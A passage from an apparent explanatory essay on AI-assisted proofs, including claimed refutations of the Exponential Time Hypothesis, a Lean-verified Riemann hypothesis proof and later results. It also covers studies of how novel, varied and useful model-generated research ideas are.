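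Some may also feel that OpenAI used a loophole, because its method depends on a force and many experts think of the Navier–Stokes problem without one. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof that the equations can blow up without a force. *Levent Alpöge ne yaptı?* (2026) describes the proof as an unpolished draft and says they had not yet published the numerical certificate that would confirm it.

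### 3-SAT and exhaustive search

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a conjecture about the limits of search. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether *n* on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and is obeyed if at least one of those switches is in its named position. For example, a rule might require switch 4 to be off or switch 7 to be on. Brute-force search tries all 2ⁿ settings, about 10³⁰ for 100 switches.

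Computer scientists have had better methods for decades. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) mentions two of the main ones. The first, a random local search, starts from a random setting of the switches, repeatedly picks a broken rule and flips one of its switches at random, and starts again after about 3*n* flips. It needs roughly (4/3)ⁿ starts, or 3 × 10¹² for 100 switches. The second, PPSZ, sets the switches in a random order and guesses only those whose values it cannot quickly deduce from the rules. Its refined versions take about 1.307ⁿ attempts, or 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 switches.

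With either method, every extra switch still multiplies the work by a fixed factor. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. Under their hypothesis, 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. If they are right, better algorithms could lower the known exponent, but never below δ*n*.

To refute this, an algorithm must run in time 2^(o(*n*)), which means that the exponent divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The algorithms that AI models found at OpenAI and Anthropic have an exponent of at most a constant times

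*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

This exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of *n*, but very slowly. If the constant were 1, it would be 0.71*n* for a million switches and still 0.36*n* for 10¹⁰⁰ switches.

### How the algorithms work

Both algorithms count all the good settings, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one. In hard problems, the rules connect all the switches. If the switches instead fell into two groups of 50 with no rule connecting the groups, one could count the good settings in each group and multiply the two counts, trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

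OpenAI's paper gives a way round this, which Dias and Lima explain with a small example. In it, 1 means on and 0 means off. The rule "*a* or *b*" gets the score 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is 1 if the setting satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the scores of all the rules for each setting, then adding the products over all settings, gives the number of good settings.

Take the rules "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3". Five of the eight settings obey both, but the rules share switch 2, so the problem does not split. In the second rule only, replace switch 2 with the blend

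(1 − *T*) × switch 2 + *T* × switch 3.

The total is now 5 − 2*T*. When *T* is 0, this is the original problem. When *T* is 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits into a pair of switches with three good settings and a single switch with one good setting, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so going back from *T* = 1 to *T* = 0 adds 2 and gives 5, the correct count. The algorithm computes the answer to a hard problem from easier problems in the same family.

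In a real problem the line becomes a complicated curve, and the algorithm needs the curve's value and several rates of change at a number of positions. The problem also doesn't split completely at these positions, because the groups still share a few summaries, such as how many switches in a group are on. The algorithm has to try every combination of their values. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the groups small without needing too many summaries or rates of change.

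Anthropic's algorithm starts from *K* tables of numbers, with a string of bits on the link between every two tables. Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that the algorithm uses a sum of positive and negative terms, each easy to compute, in place of the tests for whether linked tables agree. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process. Each round squares the number of tables the algorithm can handle and divides the exponent per bit by √2. Squaring *K* doubles log *K*, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log *K*), which explains the square root in the running time. Progress is slow because halving the exponent requires going from *K* tables to *K*⁴.

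Neither algorithm will speed up any real computation. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant in OpenAI's general bound were 3, it would beat brute force only above about 10¹²⁶ switches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The constants they extracted from the proof are much worse. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones at about 2 to the power 2.2 × 10¹² variables, and lowers this to 2 to the power 8.6 × 10⁹. Claude models developed the proofs for Majdoddin's paper, while Majdoddin chose the questions and decided on every statement. Others simplified the original argument, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says the first simpler proofs appeared within days.

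The damage to other research is also smaller than it first seemed. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on ETH, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of those results survive in slightly weaker form under a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis rules out running times of 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because √(log *n*) grows more slowly than any power of *n*.

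### A refutation without a human approach

Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* gives the same date for OpenAI's proof. Impagliazzo told reporters that the coincidence was a complete shock.

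If Anthropic's account is right, nobody played the part here that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa played for Navier–Stokes, which is strong evidence against the view that AI needs a new human idea for each advance. The components still came mostly from people. OpenAI's algorithm, for example, combines a standard way of breaking up formulas, the reconstruction of curves from a few values, and error-correcting codes. Anthropic's statement covers only the core algorithm, so people may have chosen the problem and told the model to try a refutation. That would have been a useful hint, since most of the field accepted the hypothesis, but it would not have been a new idea. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years.

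Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but that bound still refutes ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to organise an independent review, but said that no one should take their participation as certification. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which the company promised to publish.

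All three gave AFP their reactions, which The Standard published in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Williams felt vindicated. Paturi was surprised, but thinks people can still decide where research should go. Impagliazzo would have preferred the discovery to come from a human "who could explain their thought process", which he thinks is often more valuable than the solution. He said the same researchers used to do both the glamorous work of solving problems and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining. He said AI now seems likely to do most of the solving and leave people the rest "until next year, when AI progresses further".

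This loss is real, but it concerns what people learn from a discovery and does not show that the machine needed human ideas to make the discovery.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, and it implies that the number of primes up to *x* stays within roughly √*x* of a known estimate. In August, a version of Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line to more than two thirds. The full proof, which Alpöge released on 20 November, used a different approach.

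According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge's four-page account starts from a proof Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis there is that certain equations, in an arithmetic with only *q* numbers, have about *q* solutions, give or take a fixed multiple of √*q*.

Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* that is zero *m* times over at each of *N* points must satisfy

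*mN* ≤ *D*.

If the degree is 1,000 and every zero counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. We check that a zero is repeated by taking derivatives. The method fails for ordinary numbers because a number such as 8 has no derivative in the way that the polynomial *x*³ has the derivative 3*x*².

Alpöge says he replaced this step with a long chain of transformations. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies them as theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that the chain should have √*X* links, where *X* is a quantity in the argument. As in the unit distance disproof, the machine's contribution lets part of the construction grow without limit.

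HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives Alpöge's timeline of the work, which began on 6 October and took about six weeks. Two weeks in, he was still trying various methods. The breakthrough came on 15 November from combining several techniques, and the next day the argument also covered the generalised hypothesis, which says the same of a wider family of functions.

By this account, a person chose the problem, the starting point and the general direction, so the case is closer to collaboration than the refutation of ETH was. But Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also says that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense". His account is therefore good evidence of his own contribution but weaker evidence of Claude's. Claude's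 suggestion about the length of a chain sounds small, but it may be only the part of its work that was easiest to describe briefly.

Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told AFP that the argument looked seriously complicated and that he didn't think any human had been close to finding it. He expects there are simpler ways to do it.

### Checking a proof that nobody has read

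Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. He said a machine-written version in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages and would be unreadable.

Even with a Lean proof, people have to check that the final theorem is the one they wanted, and that nobody has slipped in an extra assumption or exploited a flaw in the checking program. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof a day after the release. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

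ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes the checks by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. He compiled every file and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The statement matched the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. One of the independent checkers processed the whole proof in just over three minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. He also confirmed a 76,000-line version, posted on 25 November, that is about 230 times shorter than the original.

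Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who had studied the unit distance proof, called the original Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Alpöge plans to write it up properly once he does. Mathematicians may learn a lot from understanding the proof. In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Hector Pasten says that a proof people understood would complete a partly known dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". The length of the code is a poor guide to how many new ideas it contains, because machine-written proofs can spell out routine steps at great length. The much shorter version suggests that a good deal of the original consisted of such steps.

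Institutions will take longer to give credit. The Clay Institute considers awarding a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics has protested against presenting such work as progress in the discipline, and other researchers have dismissed the protest as professional self-interest.

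### Two later results

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of the classes P and NP, and whether they differ depends on how hard it is to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, which resembles the determinant. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Fast methods exist for computing determinants of any size. The proofs show that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute permanents, although the two definitions differ only in their signs.

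On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it. The paper lists Claude as its author. It is five pages long, so in this case at least, mathematicians can read the whole argument.

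## Machine research ideas judged by experts and then carried out

A proof checker can settle whether a mathematical argument works, but most research has no equivalent. Someone with a new idea for making a chatbot more accurate usually has to implement the idea and measure the results. Two linked studies from Stanford University tested how good machine-generated research ideas are. In the first, experts judged written descriptions of the ideas, and in the second, researchers carried them out.

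### Ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from 49 language-technology researchers with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year. All the ideas were about prompting, meaning better ways to instruct a language model, which people can test without expensive hardware. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as social bias or mathematics, and the system produced an idea on the same topic. It worked in four steps:

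1. It searched for papers on the topic and ranked them by relevance.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Each prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them.
3. A program removed ideas that were too similar to earlier ones.
4. The model compared the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, and those that won most often went forward.

All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small test, experts then correctly identified proposals as human or machine only half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing the source of the proposals. They also reviewed a third set of ideas, which the study's first author had picked from the system's output. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

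| | Human ideas | Machine ideas, chosen by the model | Machine ideas, chosen by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The machine's lead in novelty held up in three statistical analyses. Its ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

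The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in two and compared how each half separated the best ideas from the worst, the halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

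Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, and later batches contained fewer and fewer new ones. Producing more would hardly help. In a simple model where a system draws at random from 200 equally likely ideas, the first 1,000 draws produce about 99% of them, and the next 3,000 are almost entirely repeats.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. The machine had produced 24 of the ideas, and people had produced the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote short papers about their results. They could change details such as the test data but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

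| | Human ideas: before | After | Change | Machine ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.010 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.049 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.078 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.760 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.052 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.879 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.628 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.976 |

Once the ideas were carried out, scores for the machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that the machine ideas lost the advantage they had as written proposals, and weaker evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

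Careless work on the machine ideas is an unlikely explanation. People spent less time on them (an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for the human ideas), but reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about equally for both groups. Some machine proposals were unrealistic, such as those requiring large panels of native speakers to rate a model's answers. Researchers replaced such panels with automatic scoring in six projects, but excluding those projects did not change the conclusions.

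A better explanation is that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." Once reviewers had results, they noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, heavy computing requirements and small or absent improvements. The system's selection process may have made the fall in scores larger, since its pairwise comparisons favoured ideas that looked good in writing.

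The fall in novelty is more surprising, because an idea can be new whether or not it works. Perhaps an unfamiliar combination of terms looks original in a proposal, and the finished paper makes it easier to see how close the method is to existing ones. The scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases. The machine ideas that had seemed most exciting as proposals even tended to be less exciting afterwards. In Simonton's formula, an idea's creativity depends on both how useful and how unlikely it was. An expert reading a proposal can judge how unusual it looks, but mostly has to guess how useful it will be.

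### Tests with newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old. Nobody appears to have repeated the execution study with 2026 models and human researchers, but newer experiments test parts of it.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write over 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computer science, using only papers published up to the end of 2025. They mainly wanted to see how closely the proposals matched what researchers went on to publish, but they also had experts compare proposals with 2026 papers without being told which was which. The machine proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so those ideas were probably weak rather than opportunities people had missed.

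These experts found a weakness in the written ideas that the Stanford reviewers had found only after the ideas were carried out. But the comparison favours people, because researchers had already carried out the human ideas and chosen to publish them, which removes many failures. Some of the models were small and inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result may not apply to the strongest models.

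Models can now carry out some of their own ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas for improving language model training, then wrote and ran the code. Many of the experiments ran successfully, and each model's best idea beat the standard method the researchers started from.

Producing one good idea in 50 is much easier than producing 24 that are good on average. If each idea has a 2% chance of being an improvement, a set of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one. A person who spends 100 hours on each idea needs most of them to be good, while a system that can test ideas with little effort needs only an occasional success, because the experiments show which ideas work. This approach works best when a single number measures success, as it did here, and when a test takes hours rather than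 years.

However, training a model on the results can make its ideas less varied. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) reports that this happened when researchers rewarded a model for ideas that did well in such experiments. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can narrow the range of a model's solutions in the same way.

### A trade-off between novelty and usefulness

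Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, suggest a deeper reason why ratings fell once the ideas were carried out. They argue that any system that creates by combining things has to trade novelty against usefulness, and that this is still true of larger models.

They tested the idea in an artificial world made up of concepts joined by labelled links. A model first learned the links. It then had to find a route between two distant concepts that used certain labels and avoided others. The route's novelty was

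*a* × number of steps + *b* × average surprise of its labels,

where *a* and *b* are fixed weights and a rarer label is more surprising. Its usefulness was zero if it broke any rule, and otherwise rose with the number of rules. Multiplying the two gave its creativity.

Suppose all the weights are 1 and surprise is measured in bits. A three-step route whose labels have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has an average surprise of 2 and a novelty of 5. If the route has to include one label and avoid another, and it does both, its usefulness is 2 × 2 = 4 and its creativity is 20. If it breaks either rule, its creativity is zero.

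Larger models scored better overall. But as the number of rules grew, models failed more often by breaking them than by being unoriginal, and the trade-off between originality and following the rules persisted at every model size. Schapiro and colleagues conclude that current language models may have limited long-term creative potential.

That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. The models had between 1 million and 100 million parameters, so even the largest was smaller than the OPT-125m model in the *Nature* study of model collapse. The scoring also creates part of the trade-off, because a longer route counts as more novel and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. More novel ideas may well carry more chances for error in real research too, but the experiment cannot be used to measure how strong that link is.

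Later results only partly support the idea that models must trade usefulness for novelty. In a newer test called Kombine, Schapiro and colleagues asked 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to connect unrelated things such as photosynthesis and bread. One task was to find an abstract description that fitted both things and use it to invent a new concept. Models that made more original associations also found valid descriptions more often (a correlation of 0.48). This correlation should be negative if better models could gain novelty only by giving up usefulness. There could still be a trade-off within each model if its strangest answers are its least reliable.

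Kombine also included 75 adults recruited online. They found a valid description 13% of the time, compared with an average of 43% for the models. The adults were not scientists or artists, so the result does not show that models combine ideas better than human experts.

General ability seems to help with some kinds of creativity much more than others. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.61 between models' scores on Kombine and on a broad knowledge test. The correlation was only 0.18 for LiveIdeaBench, which asks for a research idea based on a single keyword. In *CreativeBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro improved at combining known solutions but got slightly worse at exploring beyond them. So larger models do not automatically produce better research ideas, but these results do not establish an unavoidable trade-off.

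### Similar answers from different models

A single model generated the 4,000 ideas, of which only 200 were distinct. Asking several models may not solve this repetition, because different models often give similar answers too. Zhong and colleagues cite this finding from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, which studied answers to open-ended requests.

In Kombine, researchers asked recent models to blend opera and documentary film. Claude Fable 5.1 invented "testimony opera" and Gemini 3.7 Flash invented "docu-opera", both of which used archive footage and took their melodies from recorded speech. Of the 2,070 concepts that the 35 models invented, 20% shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair of things. Two models from the same company were about twice as likely to match as two from different companies.

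The largest study of this sameness used poems. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had each of 19 models write a request for a poem for every combination. They gave all 70,680 requests to 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and collected about 1.13 million poems. Asked for a haiku about prison, a model from the OLMo family began with "Cold stone walls confine" and one from the Llama family with "Cold steel walls confine". Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral models opened one poem in six with "In twilight's hush".

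The models produced many different rhymes but seldom used most of them. Even the least varied model rhymed 3,794 different words, and the most varied produced over 20,000 different rhyming pairs. Depending on the model, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes. The figure was 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems, although that collection is far smaller and has a different mix of forms and subjects. Larger models had more rhymes, but rhymes were not reliably a larger share of their vocabulary.

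### Models that know less about a subject

If models repeat familiar ideas because their training data contains so many of them, removing some of that data might help. D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, tested this on dental hygiene, vaccination, and two methods of training neural networks, neuroevolution and backpropagation. They made "naive" models with little knowledge of one of these subjects but ordinary knowledge of everything else.

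Researchers trained a model with about a billion parameters from scratch, after deleting every training text that matched a list of terms for the subject. Doing this with large models is too expensive, so they instead tried to remove knowledge of the subject from a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data had covered it. They fine-tuned this model for longer than usual on data that left the subject out, until it did badly on questions about the subject.

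Each naive model then proposed solutions to problems in the subject it lacked knowledge of. A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as a mentor and developed each proposal into a concrete plan. The naive models' first ideas were consistently more novel and more useful than those of ordinary models of the same size, and the mentor improved them further. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it had never heard of the subject worked less well, because it could not fully suppress its knowledge.

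Without strict instructions, the mentor replaced unusual suggestions with more conventional ones. When a proposal contained several ideas, it tended to pick the most standard one. It avoided unusual ideas even though it could develop them well.

In this experiment, less human input produced more novel ideas, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. But no verifier checked these proposals and nobody carried them out, so they may have the same weakness as the Stanford machine ideas. The models were small, and D'Ambrosio and colleagues say the benefit appeared only for subjects within the models' abilities. Even the final plans depended on human knowledge of the subject, which the mentor supplied.

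### Whether sameness is a limit or a habit

The evidence suggests that models' proposals are alike mostly by default, because they vary much more when the models are steered away from their first choice. Zhong and colleagues measured the share of each proposal's content that did not appear in similar proposals from the same model, giving rarer content more weight. For research on machine learning systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% when it chose its own direction and 53% when each copy of the model received a topic and could consult earlier proposals. With the same help, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 81%, close to the 85% for human papers.

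Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, took the choice of direction away from the language model altogether. They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring ideas, which can form about 3.4 million combinations of three. One small model estimated how well the ideas in a combination fitted together (coherence). Another estimated how unlikely existing researchers were to think of it (unavailability). The system then ranked the combinations by

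0.3 × coherence + 0.7 × unavailability,

with each quantity measured in standard deviations from the average. A combination one standard deviation above average in coherence and two in unavailability scores 0.3 + 1.4 = 1.7.

Claude Opus 4.7 turned the system's top 300 combinations into short proposals, and did the same for combinations that it and Gemini 3.1 Pro had chosen. The system's set was more varied than the language models' sets, and human experts rated its ideas about as highly as those in the best of the models' sets. Claude could therefore write good proposals from unusual combinations that it did not tend to choose. The result also counts against a strict trade-off between variety and rated quality.

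The cause of this sameness is less certain. *GENIE* (2026), a paper on measuring novelty in stories, cites several studies that attribute it to the tuning that follows pretraining. Matthews and Hamilton likewise cite evidence that this stage improves problem-solving but makes a model's output less varied overall. If tuning is the cause, the sameness is a side effect of a process that companies could change.

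But untuned base models can be repetitive too. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, gave base models a single opening sentence and made them keep writing for 4,500 tokens. Within a few hundred tokens they were repeating themselves or producing stock material such as website footers. This suggests that tuning is not the only cause, although one long text repeating itself is not quite the same problem as many separate answers being alike.

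Ono Filho then penalised repeated words and inserted a sentence on a new subject every few hundred tokens. An AI judge rated short passages 1.2 to 1.4 points out of 10 more surprising with the new subjects than with the penalty alone, but the complete texts seemed to keep starting over. He also tried the interruptions on a problem with a verifier, where the model had to write rules for packing items into containers as they arrive. With the interruptions, the model wrote three to four times as many different working rules, but its best rule was no better than without them.

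## Predicting ideas published after a model was trained

A model cannot have copied an idea first published after its training data ended. In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing models on a discovery too recent to be in their training data and checking whether they start to generate the right questions. Such a test is hard to score. A model could propose countless ideas, so it will rarely propose the one in a particular paper, and if researchers give it hints, a match may be due mostly to the hints.

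### Charging a model for hints

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) deals with this by counting every hint against the model being tested. That model, the generator, plays a version of Twenty Questions with a guide, a second model that has read a summary of the target paper.

1. The generator asks a multiple-choice question about the idea and gives each answer a probability, *p*. The probabilities add up to one.
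2. The guide picks an answer and can tell the generator nothing else.
3. The generator pays −log₂ *p* bits for that answer, the same penalty that a language model receives for each token in pretraining.
4. The generator thinks again and asks another question, until it is ready to submit an idea.
5. A third model judges whether the submitted idea matches the target. If it accepts the idea only some of the time, the generator pays −log₂ of that fraction as well.

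The total, *K*, is the compression cost, because the guide's answers are a short code that the generator can use to rebuild the idea. *K* resembles Gowers's hint length, but it is an actual number of bits.

The paper illustrates this with ResNet, a well-known neural network design in which each block of layers learns only a correction to its input, while a shortcut carries the input past the block unchanged. The generator's first question is which field the idea belongs to, and it gives language processing a probability of 0.45, computer vision 0.30 and robotics 0.25. The guide picks computer vision, which adds −log₂ 0.30, or 1.74 bits. After two more answers, the total is 7.38 bits. The generator then submits the idea of learning corrections with shortcuts, and the judge accepts it.

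### From bits to a probability

Wen and colleagues prove that if a generator needs *K* bits of guidance on average to produce an idea, it would produce that idea without guidance with probability at least 2^(−*K*).

To see why, suppose the generator answers its own questions, drawing each answer at random with the probabilities it assigned. In the ResNet example, it picks computer vision with probability 0.30 and then the guide's other two answers with a combined probability of about 0.02. It therefore follows the guide's whole path with probability 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, or about 1 in 167, which is 2^(−7.38). If its internal random choices are also the same, it produces the same idea. Other paths may also lead to that idea, which can only raise the chance of reaching it.

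The number of bits, *K*, can vary from run to run. If *K* is 4 in half the runs and 8 in the other half, the unaided chance is at least the average of 1/16 and 1/256, or 3.3%. Using the average *K* of 6 gives 1/64, or 1.6%, which is lower and so still a safe minimum. The same holds for any mixture of values because 2^(−*K*) is a convex function of *K*.

### Results on 87 papers

The test set was 87 deep-learning papers that topped Hugging Face's daily list between May and early September 2026. Wen and colleagues screened out papers that a generator could recall from the title. To pass, an idea had to contain the paper's central object and the mechanism that defines it, in any wording.

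One example from their development set is SkillNet, a paper on a shared library of skills for AI agents. Claude Fable 5 needed 11.9 bits to find the right area of research. By 32.8 bits it had the idea of a reusable skill library, and by 48.2 it had added a shared hub where a language model checks what others contribute. It didn't reach an organised scheme of how the skills relate to one another until 62.0 bits, and the judge accepted the idea at 64.1.

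| Generator | Median cost (bits) | Cost that covers 80% of papers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69.9 | 104.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 141.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 | 111.0 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 102.4 | Not reached |

A mixture that picks one of the top three models at random had a median of only 55.8 bits. On any paper, the mixture uses at most log₂ 3, or 1.6, bits more than the best of the three models, so it gains when different models do best on different papers. Mixing two runs of Opus 5 on the development set saved only about 2 bits, so most of the 14-bit gain seems to come from differences between the models. This suggests that their ideas are less alike than their poems.

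Gzip, a standard compression program, needs a median of 5,712 bits to store the summary of a target idea. This comparison favors the models, because gzip has to preserve every word and has no built-in information about machine learning. A fairer comparison is between two figures for GLM 5.3, which needs 1,147 bits to reproduce a summary word for word and 102 bits to recover the essence of the idea.

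Opus 5 used an average of 72 bits on each of the 74 papers it solved. About 15 of these went on the area of research and the type of contribution, and about 44 on keywords. When the guide rejected all the phrases Opus 5 had suggested, the model could guess the first two letters of the missing phrase instead. These letter hints made up a fifth of the keyword choices but used nearly half of the keyword bits. The model's first guesses often did not include a paper's central concept, which gives some support to the sceptics.

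### One chance in 6 × 10¹⁶

A figure of 55.8 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in 6 × 10¹⁶. A system that produced a million ideas a second would need about 2,000 years to make that many attempts. But this figure is a minimum, and it applies to one particular idea.

The true chance may be much higher because the guide can miss routes to the idea that take fewer bits. The opening questions also use more bits than necessary because they give every branch of a fixed tree of 3,035 research topics equal probability. The number of bits depends heavily on how developers train a model after pretraining. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share a pretrained base, but on a less strict version of the test, the median was 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 and 53.4 for GLM 5.3.

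More importantly, a model can be very unlikely to produce one particular idea and still be likely to produce a good one. GLM 5.3 has a probability of about 2^(−1147) of writing a typical summary word for word, yet it can easily write other summaries that are just as good. If there were 6 × 10¹⁵ ideas as good as the target, and the mixture produced each with the same probability as the target, one in ten of its outputs would be that good. Nobody knows how many such ideas exist. Wen and colleagues also warn against treating the cost as a threshold that models must pass before they can do research alone.

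A finite bit count also doesn't refute the strong version of the claim, since random typing would have one too. We would need to know how many bits an expert requires, but Wen and colleagues compare the models only with each other and with text compression. An expert asked to guess an unnamed deep-learning paper would also need bits to identify the topic.

Language models do all the evaluating, with Opus 5 summarising the papers, Fable 5 acting as guide and GPT-5.5 as judge. Wen and colleagues noticed some vague wording in the submitted ideas, and a vague idea can match more targets. Language models also have unusually good knowledge of deep learning, and they may have contributed to some of the 87 papers. A model could also have learned a paper's idea without recognising its title. If that had happened often, older papers should have been easier for the mixture to match, but the difficulty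 had no significant link with a paper's date.

The guide also chooses among the ideas, which Poincaré thought was the hard part. The test measures whether a model can reach a good idea among many others, not whether it would recognise that idea as good. Si and colleagues found that even experts are poor at judging ideas that haven't been carried out.

### Predicting an insight from two earlier papers

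In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others linked viscous blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He proposed fish oil as a treatment. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make this kind of connection. The model reads summaries of two "parent" papers and tries to produce the insight that a later paper drew from combining them.

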